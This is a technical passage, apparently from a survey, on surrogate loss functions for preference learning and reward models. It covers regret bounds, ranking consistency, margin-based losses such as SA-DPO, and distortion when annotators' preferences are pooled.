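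Smooth losses have an offsetting advantage. Frongillo and Waggoner note that with n training examples, the regret of a smooth loss typically falls like 1/n, while that of a piecewise-linear loss is likely to fall like 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the smooth loss has a regret of 0.0001, whose square root is 0.01. The piecewise-linear loss has a regret of 0.01, which carries over to the errors without taking a square root, so both losses give the same error rate. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, found the same trade-off in a family of smoothed hinge losses. When the error rates are equal, the smooth loss is the better choice for a developer who also wants probabilities.

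With more than two classes, some popular losses fail the consistency condition. One is the Crammer-Singer loss, which extends the hinge to several classes. It adds 1 to every wrong class's score, takes the highest resulting score, and subtracts the correct class's score. Suppose annotators choose among three responses with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Equal scores give an expected loss of 1, while giving the first response a lead of a (up to 1) gives an expected loss of 1 + 0.2a. A tie therefore has a lower expected loss than a lead for the first response, even though annotators choose that response most often. Frongillo and Waggoner's linear bound still applies to such losses, but for a different task, such as classification in which the model may abstain.

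### A smooth loss with a linear bound

Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) claim in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* that the trade-off is avoidable. Their convolutional Fenchel-Young losses are convex and smooth, and have a linear regret bound for any task with finitely many labels and predictions.

The construction starts from an ordinary regulariser and subtracts the lowest expected cost attainable on the task. In terms of generalised entropies, this means adding the task's own entropy to the usual one. For a pair with Shannon's entropy and the error count, the sum is

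H(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η) + min(η, 1 − η).

The last term puts a corner at η = ½. Working out the Fenchel-Young loss for this case gives

- log(1 + e^(1−v)) if v ≥ 1
- log 2 + (1 − v)/2 if v is between −1 and 1
- 1 + log(1 + e^(−1−v)) if v ≤ −1.

This loss is the logistic loss split at v = 0, where its slope is −½, with a line segment of the same slope inserted between the halves.

The linear bound holds because the surrogate regret is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is the log-loss regret of the stated probability. The second is a weighted average of the error regrets of the two possible answers, with weights (1 + v)/2 and (1 − v)/2 when v is between −1 and 1. The model's predicted answer always has a weight of at least one half, so the surrogate regret is at least half the error regret. A surrogate regret of 0.005 therefore allows an error regret of at most 0.01, a tenth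 of what the logistic loss allows.

We can also recover probabilities from the score difference v. A value above 1 converts to σ(v − 1), one below −1 converts to σ(v + 1), and anything in between converts to 50%. The expected loss for the 70% pair is lowest at v = 1.847, which converts back to 70%. Because the log-loss regret is one part of the split, Pinsker's inequality still limits the root-mean-square probability error to 0.05. According to Cao and colleagues, earlier researchers had conjectured that no loss could have both a linear bound and recoverable probabilities.

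Their theorems compare the model with the best of all possible functions and need a strongly convex regulariser whose conjugate is finite for every score. Shannon's entropy and half the squared norm both qualify. Computing a gradient requires solving a small minimisation problem. In classification, this takes little more than sorting the scores, as with sparsemax, and the trained model picks the class with the highest score.

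The result doesn't contradict Frongillo and Waggoner, because the loss has no curvature on its straight piece and so is not strongly convex at zero. Bartlett and colleagues derive their fast learning rates from strict convexity, which a straight piece also lacks, so the regret of the new loss may fall more slowly than that of the logistic loss as data accumulate. The main text of Cao and colleagues' paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the better bound leads to fewer errors in practice.

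For two classes, a simpler loss has the same combination of properties. It replaces the hinge loss between v = 0.5 and v = 1.5 with the curve (1.5 − v)²/2, which rounds off the corner. The loss is still convex, it is now smooth, and its regret is still at least half the error regret. Its minimiser also now moves along the curve as η changes, so a probability can be read from it. The earlier construction matters more because it works for any finite table of costs.

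The general bound is weaker, however, because the factor of 2 becomes N, the number of possible predictions. With 1,000 classes and a regret of 0.005, the bound on the error regret is 5, which is useless because error regret can't exceed 1. The ordinary log loss keeps its bound of √(2r) for any number of classes, so with 1,000 classes the linear bound is better only when r is below two millionths. Cao and colleagues reduce the factor for tasks with more structure. For twenty yes-or-no tags, with error measured as the number of wrong tags, it falls from more than a million to 21. Choosing the prediction at random, with probabilities equal to the weights in the split, reduces the factor to 1 for every task.

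### When one kind of error costs more

Counting errors gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but in many applications one kind is worse. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a chatbot's response is acceptable, and showing an unacceptable response is three times as bad as withholding an acceptable one. The best policy is to show a response only if its probability of being acceptable is above 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

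A developer can build these penalties into the log loss by giving acceptable examples a weight of 1 and unacceptable ones a weight of 3. A true probability of 0.7 then produces an output of 0.7/(0.7 + 3 × 0.3) = 0.4375, and the system withholds the response because this is below 0.5. A model trained without weights outputs 0.7, which is below the 0.75 cutoff, so the decision is the same.

The difference appears if the two mistakes become equally serious. The unweighted model then needs only a new cutoff of 50%. The weighted model needs a cutoff of 25%, which someone who reads its output as a probability could easily get wrong. A model trained with the hinge loss needs retraining, because its output can't be read as a probability.

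Gans examines both approaches and calls the costs "preferences", meaning the decision-maker's preferences, not the annotators'. His argument for keeping costs out of training depends on learning being imperfect. Regularisation, limited data and early stopping all make it harder for a model to tell cases apart, so it learns only the distinctions that reduce the loss enough. If weighting makes those distinctions reduce the loss by less, the model's predictions move towards the average.

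To illustrate his argument, suppose withholding an acceptable response costs 1 and showing an unacceptable one costs 3, so the system should show a response only if it has at least a 75% chance of being acceptable. Suppose also that unweighted training separates responses into two equal groups, with 40% and 80% chances of being acceptable. Showing only the second group gives an average cost of 0.5 per response. If weighted training instead separates the responses only into equal groups with true chances of 50% and 70%, neither group reaches 75%, so the system shows nothing and the average cost rises to 0.6. Changing the cutoff afterwards cannot separate the 40% and 80% groups again.

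Whether weighting has this effect depends on a detail that developers may overlook. At a true probability q, weights w₁ on positives and w₀ on negatives multiply the curvature of the log loss's entropy by

w₁w₀ / ((1 − q)w₀ + qw₁).

Gans's theorem applies only if this factor is at most one everywhere, which requires that neither weight exceeds one. With weights of 1/3 and 1, the factor at q = 0.7 is 0.625, and weighting reduces the incentive to learn. Tripling both weights expresses the same relative costs but makes the loss stronger relative to the regularisation. The factor rises to 1.875, and weighting then increases the incentive. The more dependable argument for unweighted training is that the same model can then be used with any costs.

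Gans argues for building the costs into training because of how people use the predictions. He cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received probabilities from an AI system. They knew that the scores were well calibrated, but many overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. Gans models this by assuming that more informative predictions take more attention to use. Weighted training is then better if the attention it saves outweighs the loss in decision quality, or if people would otherwise ignore the tool. This assumes that users must work with the model's raw output. A designer who can turn a 70% into an explicit recommendation to withhold can reduce the effort without changing the training.

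The convolutional construction could also be adapted to this example by replacing min(η, 1 − η) in the entropy with the lowest expected cost, min(η, 3(1 − η)). This moves the corner from 50% to 75%. The loss then has a linear bound for these costs and still recovers the true probability.

### Bounds for a restricted class of models

All the bounds so far compare a model with the best of all possible functions, which may be far better than anything the model could represent. H-consistency bounds instead use the best that a given class of models can do. (The H stands for the hypothesis set, the class of functions that training can choose from.)

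Suppose every pair has η = 0.7, and heavy regularisation keeps all score differences between −0.5 and 0.5. The best such model scores each favoured response 0.5 higher than the other. It makes no avoidable errors, but its expected logistic loss is 0.624, above the unrestricted minimum of 0.611, so the ordinary bound allows an error regret of up to 0.16. An H-consistency bound measures surrogate regret from 0.624, the lowest loss possible within the limits, and correctly gives an error regret of zero.

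The comparison is harder when the restriction links different pairs. The earlier model, whose only input is which response is longer, gives every longer response a 60% chance of being preferred, although the true probability is 70% on three quarters of pairs and 30% on the rest. It could match the true probability on any single pair, but not on all of them at once. The minimisability gap measures this conflict as the lowest average loss attainable in the class minus the average of the lowest losses attainable on each pair separately. Here it is 0.062 for the logistic loss and 0.1 for the error count.

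An H-consistency bound adds the gap to the regret on each side. For the best length-only model, the logistic regret is 0 and the logistic gap is 0.062, and √(2 × 0.062) is 0.35. Subtracting the error count's gap of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.25 on how many more errors this model makes than the best length-only model. The true difference is 0, because they are the same model. The bound is therefore useful only when the gap is small. A reward model faces this kind of linked restriction when it must give each response one score across many pairs.

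Cao and colleagues prefer to compare with all functions because they expect very large models to be flexible enough, and they consider the extension to restricted classes straightforward once the gap is included. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proves linear H-consistency bounds for a family of smooth losses covering binary, multiclass and structured tasks, and claims that this is the first such explicit family. Frongillo and Waggoner's theorem implies that a smooth loss with such a bound can't be strongly convex near the point where the decision changes.

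## One score for many pairs: when pairwise guarantees fail for rankings

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't set the score difference for each pair independently. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, whatever the annotators think of that pair. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but their scores have only nine differences that can vary independently. The guarantees for a single pair come from minimising the expected loss on that pair alone. They carry over directly only if one set of scores minimises the loss on every pair at once. Otherwise, minimising the combined loss means trading off some pairs against others, which can change how the responses are ranked.

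### When one set of scores fits every pair

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, so that some set of true scores gives the right probability for every pair. With a strictly proper loss and the sigmoid, these scores minimise the expected loss on every pair at once. Any other minimiser must match the probability for every pair that annotators compare, so it must have the same score differences on those pairs. If a chain of comparisons links each response to every other, the scores are determined up to a constant added to all of them.

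The fit can determine the difference between two responses' scores only if a chain of comparisons links them. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never across the two groups, the fit cannot determine the difference between A and C. With finite data, a response that has won all its comparisons also has no finite best score under the logistic loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that the fitted scores exist and are unique up to a constant if every response wins at least once against every other.

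### Ranking positive items above negative ones

In one classical ranking problem, the Bradley-Terry form holds automatically. Each item has a positive or negative label, such as "relevant" or "irrelevant" for a document, and the model should score positive items higher. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, Gao and Zhou (2012) asked which margin losses lead to the best AUC when training uses pairs of items with different labels.

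Let the two items in a pair have probabilities q and q′ of being positive. Given that exactly one is positive, the odds that it is the first are

q(1 − q′) / (q′(1 − q)),

which is the first item's own odds divided by the second's. The log-odds for the pair are therefore a difference of two scores, one per item. Scores equal to the items' log-odds minimise the logistic loss on every pair at once, and half the log-odds do the same for the exponential loss. According to Gao and Zhou, these two losses are special in this respect.

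The hinge loss on a single pair is lowest when the item more likely to be positive scores exactly 1 higher than the other. Three items with different probabilities can't meet this condition on every pair. For example, three equally common items with probabilities of 40%, 50% and 70% of being positive meet the conditions of Gao and Zhou's counterexample. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 put them in the right order, but the outer two are then 2 apart, and the loss on that pair is 3 whenever the 40% item is the positive one. With each pair weighted by how often its labels differ, the total hinge loss is 1.06, while scores of 0, 0 and 1 give the minimum, 1.04. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore ties the 40% item with the 50% item, which lowers AUC by about two percentage points.

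Classification calibration is necessary for this kind of ranking but not sufficient. Gao and Zhou prove that a convex loss is consistent with AUC if it has no corners, never increases, and slopes downwards at zero. The hinge loss fails only because of its corner at v = 1, which is harmless when a model can score each pair separately. Rounding the corner restores the guarantee, although slight rounding separates the two tied items only slightly. The hinge loss is also consistent when every item's label is certain, and the AUC regret is then at most the hinge regret. With uncertain labels, if the logistic regret is r, the AUC regret is at most 2√r.

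A developer who has item labels can also avoid pairs by training a classifier on those labels with a strictly proper loss. The classifier recovers each item's probability, and sorting by that probability gives the best AUC. This method doesn't work for preference data, because annotators label pairs rather than single responses.

### When no set of scores fits

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. The order A, B, C therefore makes the fewest errors, averaging 0.317 per comparison. But no scores reproduce these percentages under the Bradley-Terry model, because A would have to score 0.20 higher than both B and C, which would leave B and C tied.

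If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the scores that minimise each expected loss imply the following probabilities under that loss's own link function.

| Pair | True probability | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 39% | 40% |
| A beats C | 55% | 71% | 70% |
| B beats C | 95% | 79% | 80% |

Both losses put B first. Under the logistic loss, B leads A by 0.44, and the error rate rises to 0.35. More data would not help, because these scores already minimise the losses for the true percentages. The logistic loss is classification-calibrated and its underlying log loss is strictly proper, yet the fitted scores give the wrong winner on one pair and the wrong probability on all three. The hinge loss gives A and B the same score.

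#### Why B comes first

The slope of the logistic loss is prediction minus outcome. At the minimum, these differences sum to zero for each response, so its total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. B's win probabilities against its two rivals add up to 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40, A's to 1.10 and C's to 0.50.

When all pairs are equally common, a response with score s has a predicted total of

σ(s − s₁) + σ(s − s₂) + … + σ(s − sₘ) − ½,

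where the sum runs over all m responses and the ½ removes the response's comparison with itself. This is the same increasing function of s for every response, so a higher win total always means a higher score. The same argument covers every strictly proper loss with its canonical link, including the squared loss within its valid range.

Ordering options by their average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Gölz and colleagues show that reinforcement learning from a fitted reward model selects the Borda winner if there is no penalty or limit on drift from the reference model.

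Choosing B may not be a mistake. The same percentages arise if 55% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them C, B, A. Everyone places B first or second, while 45% place A last. B averages 1.40 steps above last place and A averages 1.10, so B gives more satisfaction on average if each step is worth the same to everyone. A developer who wants to predict individual comparisons should rank A first, but one who wants to satisfy the average user may prefer B.

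#### The order depends on who meets whom

An order that changes when the annotators' preferences do not is harder to defend. If annotators compare A with B more than four times as often as each of the other pairs, both the logistic and squared losses put A first. When A–B comparisons are eight times as common, A leads B by 0.10 under the logistic loss. If nobody compares B with C, the remaining data fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with A ahead of B and C.

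The ranking also depends on which responses are compared. Suppose each pair consists of two independent draws from a pool of responses. Minimizing the logistic loss then ranks responses by their chance of beating a random draw from the pool. B comes first if C makes up more than a ninth of the pool, and A does if C is rarer. B's lead comes entirely from beating C more often than A does, so adding poor responses like C to the data helps B. Gölz and colleagues point out that leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena are in a similar position, since they fit one Bradley-Terry model to users with different tastes and tasks.

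### Negative results for general rankings

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, proved that pairwise losses have this problem much more generally. In their setting, each judgement covers some of the pairs among a query's results, and the aim is to minimise the total weight of wrongly ordered pairs. Finding the best order is NP-hard. Convex losses can usually be minimised efficiently, so none of them can lead to the best order for every population unless P = NP.

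That result might depend on tangled preferences that no realistic population has, so Duchi and colleagues also studied a low-noise case. In this case, if X has a net lead over Y, and Y has one over Z, then X's net lead over Z must be at least the sum of the two. This makes the best order easy to find, but they prove that minimizing the sum of a convex loss over the judged pairs can still give a different order.

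Unequal numbers of comparisons are enough to cause this, as in the following data.

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first response | Net lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Y and Z | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| X and Z | 100 | 60 | 20 |

X's net lead over Z is 20, well above the required 12, so X, Y, Z is clearly the best order. Minimizing the logistic loss still scores Y above X by 0.61. The hundred comparisons between X and Z put X only about 0.5 above Z, while the ten between Y and Z, all won by Y, put Y about 1.1 above Z. The ten direct comparisons between X and Y are too few and too evenly split to correct this.

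Duchi and colleagues prove the same negative result for convex losses with margins that depend on the strength of each judgement. To fix this, they average all the judgements on a query before fitting, then apply the loss only in the direction of each pair's net lead, weighted by that lead. If the average preferences contain no cycles, any convex loss that never increases and slopes downwards at zero gives the right order. On the first example, the hinge loss reaches zero with scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

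This method does not recover the probabilities. The 55% and 95% pairs have different weights, but the loss on each falls as the favourite's lead grows, so it does not penalise a score difference for exceeding the true log-odds. The method also needs many judgements on the same pair. On a 55% pair, five annotators produce the right majority only 59% of the time, and 101 annotators about 84% of the time. Preference datasets with three to five labels per pair are far from the setting where the guarantee applies.

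### Hidden groups of annotators

The groups in the A, B, C example each have a consistent ranking, but no single set of scores fits their pooled labels. This happens with less extreme groups too. If each annotator follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, the pooled preference probability is an average of sigmoids, which is generally not the sigmoid of a score difference.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) find in *RLHF and IIA* that this flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairwise data but can become serious when annotators choose from longer lists. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. A reward model trained on pairs scored GPT-4's answers higher when a large majority preferred them. When each list had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher instead.

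This happens because similar answers split the vote. Suppose 70% of annotators want an informative answer and choose at random among the three on offer, while the other 30% choose the short answer. Each informative answer wins about 23% of the time, so a softmax model fitted to these choices gives the short answer a 56% chance of beating an informative one in a pair, when the true figure is 30%. Near-duplicates violate softmax's assumption that the odds between two answers don't depend on which other answers are listed.

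#### How much average satisfaction a single score can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure how much pooling harms users. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and chooses a response with utility u₁ over one with utility u₂ with probability σ(β(u₁ − u₂)). Here β is how sharply users' choices depend on the difference in utility, and is unrelated to the constant β in direct preference optimisation. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over populations of users, of the best attainable average utility to the average utility of the language model the method produces.

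An example with β = 5 shows how a loss can arise. Suppose 45% of users value response P at 1 and Q at 0, while the other 55% value Q at 0.5 and P at 0. The first group chooses P 99.3% of the time and the second chooses Q 92.4% of the time, so Q wins 51% of all comparisons. A reward model then scores Q higher, although P has an average utility of 0.45 and Q only 0.275. The sigmoid flattens at large utility differences, so the labels barely reflect that the first group cares twice as much.

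Gölz and colleagues prove that part of this loss is unavoidable when each user gives only one comparison. Every method then has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The table gives their results for large β and unlimited data.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limited drift from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with reinforcement learning, or direct preference optimisation | between about β and a multiple of β² | at least exponential in β, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
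| Nash learning from human feedback | about β/2 | about β/2 |

Nash learning replaces the scores with a game between two language models, each trained to produce the response that more annotators prefer. In the A, B, C example, it would always choose A. It has the best possible worst-case guarantee, regardless of how the developer samples pairs. But this comparison covers only worst cases, and B has the higher average utility if utility falls by the same amount at every step of every annotator's ranking. With an ordinary population of annotators, a developer may see much less distortion from either method.

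### Does ranking need a margin?

The failures so far come from preferences that don't fit a single set of scores. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, claim that standard losses have a problem even with one pair on which everyone agrees. They use H-consistency bounds, which compare a model only with other models in its class.

Their theorem concerns model classes they call equicontinuous. For every small number ε, there must be a prompt and two different responses, such as near-synonymous answers, that no model in the class can separate by more than ε. The class must also include the model that scores everything zero and, for any pair and either winner, some model that picks that winner. The theorem states that any H-consistency bound for such a class, if it holds for all data, is useless because it allows an error regret of 1 even when the surrogate regret is zero.

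The proof puts all the data on one of these pairs, with every annotator preferring the second response. The all-zero model gives both responses the same score, and by convention a tie counts as choosing the first, so its error rate is 1. Another model in the class has an error rate of zero. But no model can score the responses more than ε apart, so the lowest possible logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−ε)), only slightly below the all-zero model's log 2. With ε = 0.01, the all-zero model's surrogate regret is about 0.005 and its error regret is 1. As ε shrinks, the surrogate regret goes to zero while the error regret stays at 1.

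The earlier bound of √(2r) limits the error regret to 0.1 at a logistic regret of 0.005. The two results are compatible because that bound uses regret relative to all functions, including those that separate the pair by an arbitrarily large margin. Relative to all functions, the all-zero model has a logistic regret of 0.693.

#### How far the theorem reaches

The proof doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. In the proof, only the regret approaches zero, while the loss stays near 0.693. Every tied or misranked label has a logistic loss of at least log 2 (about 0.693), so the error rate can't exceed the loss divided by log 2 and must reach zero if the loss does.

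The theorem also depends on a limit that holds for every model in the class. If a model separates two responses by 0.001 and the class allows its scores to be multiplied by a million, the limit no longer holds. In another theorem, Mohri and Zhong assume that the class can rank every pair correctly and scale its scores without bound. They show that, for a finite set of pairs with unanimous labels, minimising the loss of direct preference optimisation then gives the right order. They assume the limit for neural networks in general and unbounded scaling for large language models.

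Real training lies somewhere between the two. A network's weights could grow without limit, but early stopping, regularisation and restricted fine-tuning methods keep score differences finite. Text is also discrete, so with finitely many prompts and responses, the class can separate even the hardest pair by some positive amount and isn't strictly equicontinuous. The theorem is best taken as a warning about near-identical responses, which a model can put in the wrong order with almost no increase in surrogate loss. It doesn't show that a model will make many errors on ordinary data.

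#### What the margin buys

Mohri and Zhong first consider models whose scores for the two responses in every pair differ by at least γ. For the logistic loss with its constant β, the error regret is then at most the surrogate regret divided by βγ, apart from the minimisability gaps. But a continuous model can't meet this condition if it prefers the first response on one prompt and the second on another, because its score difference must pass through zero somewhere between the two prompts.

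They therefore move the margin into the loss, replacing φ(v) with φ(v − γ), which also changes the probability that a score represents. Their bound for this loss, again leaving out the minimisability gaps, is

error regret ≤ (shifted surrogate regret) / φ(−γ) + A.

The extra term A, the margin approximation gap, is the average over pairs of the lowest shifted loss, divided by φ(−γ), minus the average of the lowest error rates. It is small if the models can satisfy the margin and annotators agree.

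The negative theorem still applies to the pair despite this bound. If no model can separate the two responses by more than 0.01, A is 0.993 for the logistic loss without a margin and 0.994 with a margin of 1. The bound holds in both cases but is nearly useless. The paper describes a margin as necessary for consistency, but the bound doesn't establish this because it also holds at γ = 0. For the exponential loss, Mohri and Zhong show that the margin cancels out of the bound.

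Disagreement weakens the bound even when the model can produce any score. On the 70% pair with γ = 1, A is 0.54, which is more than the 0.4 that choosing the wrong winner adds to the error rate. A falls just below 0.4 at a margin of about 5 and never goes below 0.3. A margin doesn't resolve conflicting pairs either. The logistic loss with a margin of 1 still puts B first in the A, B, C example.

#### Margin and capacity

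A larger margin increases φ(−γ), which improves the first term, but the model may be unable to produce score differences that large. Mohri and Zhong quantify this trade-off for models whose score differences can't exceed K. On a unanimous pair, the best attainable loss divided by the normalising factor is φ(K − γ)/φ(−γ), which should be as small as possible.

They conclude that losses that rise more steeply for wrong answers give better guarantees, and they recommend powers of the hinge loss, such as its cube. The middle column below, calculated for K = 1 and γ = 2, is consistent with this conclusion. The last column gives A for the same losses when the preference probability is 70%.

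| Loss | Gap on a unanimous pair | Gap on the 70% pair |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Logistic | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Squared hinge | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Cubed hinge | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The cubed hinge goes from best to worst on the 70% pair because three labels in ten oppose the favourite, and its steep loss penalises the model heavily for each of them. All four gaps on this pair are above 0.4, so none of these bounds rules out choosing the wrong winner. The recommended losses therefore seem suited to data on which annotators nearly always agree, and preference data often don't show that much agreement.

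### Margins that depend on meaning

A fixed margin requires the same separation between nearly synonymous responses as between completely different ones. Mohri and Zhong propose structure-aware direct preference optimisation (SA-DPO), in which the margin is τ times the distance in meaning between the two responses. In their main experiments, this distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, vectors that a separate network produces from the text. Their guarantee applies to a version that divides each pair's loss by φ(−margin), which the SA-DPO objective does not do.

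For the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels. They compared SA-DPO with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no margin, and SimPO, a related method with a fixed margin and no reference model. They chose a margin of 0.7 for SimPO by searching on validation data, then set τ ≈ 3.4 for SA-DPO to give it the same average margin. They split the test pairs at the median distance in meaning and also separated out the most ambiguous fifth. The table gives the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

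| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

On another dataset, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SA-DPO again beat SimPO by about one percentage point on both halves of the test data. SA-DPO's answers also won 58.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO's on 200 prompts, as scored by the automatic judge PairRM, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. There was no such comparison with SimPO.

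The gain on the most ambiguous pairs is large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most 1.5 points. But adapting the margin may not have caused the gain, because SA-DPO also keeps the reference model, which SimPO does not. DPO with a fixed margin of 0.7 would have been the natural control.

Two smaller experiments fit the theory less well than Mohri and Zhong suggest. One trained models on 100 artificial pairs of near-identical responses. DPO stopped at a loss of 0.170, while SA-DPO reached 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute the difference to SA-DPO relaxing the margin on synonyms. But ordinary DPO has no margin to relax, and adding one can only raise the loss at a given score difference. The reported score differences were about 1.70 for DPO and 6.32 for SA-DPO, so SA-DPO separated synonyms more widely even though it was intended to tolerate them.

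The other compared losses on human preference data with a margin of 1 and a restricted fine-tuning method. Ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for identity preference optimisation and 99.7% for the cubed hinge, which is the order the theory predicts for unanimous labels. But human annotators agree much less than 99.7% of the time, so the highest figure probably reflects how closely the model fitted individual training labels, including minority votes and mistakes.

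## Reward models: what the choice of loss changes

High ranking accuracy is valuable only if it helps with what developers use a reward model for. They can use its scores to pick the best of several responses, guide reinforcement learning, or identify comparisons that are too close to call. Each use depends on a different property of the scores, so a loss that suits one may not suit another.

### What comparisons determine

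The standard loss for a reward model is the logistic loss, which is the log loss with the sigmoid as its inverse link. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that maximising the average log-probability of the annotators' choices is not the same as maximising their average probability. The logarithm is essential because, without it, training would minimise the absolute error and push the predicted probability to 1 even for a pair where annotators prefer one response only 70% of the time.

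Score differences leave a constant undetermined, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't show whether a response that scores 3 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 1 on another, or which responses are good enough. If a developer discards every response that scores below zero, the cutoff may be strict on some prompts and lenient on others.

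### What each use needs

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, so only the order of the scores matters, and their scale doesn't affect the drift from the original model. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates this drift as a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5 for n = 405.

In reinforcement learning, multiplying every score by s has the same effect as dividing the drift penalty's weight β by s, so tuning β can compensate for a uniform change of scale. But the scores from two losses rarely differ by a uniform factor. The logistic loss gives score differences of 0.85 for a 70% pair and 2.20 for a 90% pair, while the squared loss gives 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying the squared-loss scores by 2.12 makes them match on the first pair but gives only 1.69 on the second. With β = 1, training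 then multiplies the reference model's odds on the 90% pair by 5.4 instead of 9.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that any reward that ranks responses correctly, even on the wrong scale, leads to a language model with a higher average true reward than the reference model. The optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that rises with the response's score, which moves probability from worse responses to better ones. However, the improvement may not be worth the drift from the reference model. The table assumes that the reference model is equally likely to give either response in the 70% pair, that their true scores differ by 0.85, and that β = 1.

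| Scores multiplied by | Probability of the better response | Gain in average true score | KL divergence | Gain minus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.169 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.412 | 0.618 | −0.207 |

When the reward model's scores are five times too large, the average true score is highest, but the result is worse by the developer's own objective than not training at all.

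Averaging the scores of several reward models requires a common scale. Suppose a model trained with the logistic loss scores the first response 0.85 higher than the second, which corresponds to a 70% probability that the first is preferred. Another model, trained with the identity preference optimisation loss and τ = 0.1, scores the first response 1 lower, which corresponds to 40%. The average score favours the second response, although the average probability is 55% for the first. Zhang, Liu and colleagues averaged the scores of a Bradley-Terry model with those of a model trained on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. In best-of-n sampling, the combination did worse than a Bradley-Terry model alone. They attribute this to the weakness of the rating model, but mixing scales may also have contributed.

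Flagging doubtful pairs also requires probabilities. If people recheck every pair with a predicted probability between 40% and 60%, they recheck score differences between −0.41 and 0.41 under the logistic loss, but between −0.2 and 0.2 under the squared loss.

### Replacing Bradley-Terry with a classifier

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for best-of-n sampling only has to order responses correctly, and conclude that an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model. Each comparison becomes two separate training examples, a winner and a loser, and the classifier learns to label each response without seeing the other. Its log-odds for a response serve as the reward.

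The justification is that a pair is in the wrong order only if the classifier mislabels at least one of its two responses, so the rate of wrongly ordered pairs is at most the sum of the two error rates. This bound is weak when annotators disagree. On the 70% pair, even the best classifier contradicts 30% of the labels on each response, so the bound is 60%.

The classifier estimates each response's chance of beating a random opponent. Suppose the two responses of the 70% pair have true scores of 0.85 and 0, and half of all opponents score −2 and the other half 2. The better response then wins 59% of its comparisons, and the other wins 50%. The classifier would rank them correctly, but their log-odds differ by only 0.37, so a sigmoid would put the better response's chance of beating the other at 59% instead of 70%.

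The order of the two responses is reliable only if both are compared with similar responses. If the response with a true score of 0 were compared only with responses whose true score is −2, it would win 88% of the time and look like the better of the two. This should matter little when one language model writes all the responses, and more when a dataset mixes responses from strong and weak models.

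Sun and colleagues tested the idea in more than 12,000 runs. They used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations. An existing reward model replaced the annotators and also scored the results. The trained reward models were small networks or decision-tree ensembles that took a numerical summary of each response as input. They were used to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt.

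The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley-Terry models. With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' advantage grew as that share rose towards 38%. In a separate test with annotation quality held fixed, the classifiers did better throughout the range from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The simulated annotators chose the better response with probability σ(bd), where d is the difference in true scores and b sets the annotators' accuracy. This is a Bradley-Terry model with every score multiplied by b, so the logistic loss would recover the right order from unlimited data at any of these noise levels. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from how the methods learn from limited data. Best-of-500 sampling uses only the order of the scores, so these experiments don't show whether a classifier's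 scores would work as well in reinforcement learning.

Having the simulated annotators also compare responses to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. In principle, these comparisons also determine the per-prompt constants that comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined. It is less clear whether people could make such comparisons reliably. A simulated annotator can compare any two scores, but if it was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its own constants are arbitrary.

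### Trade-offs between prompts

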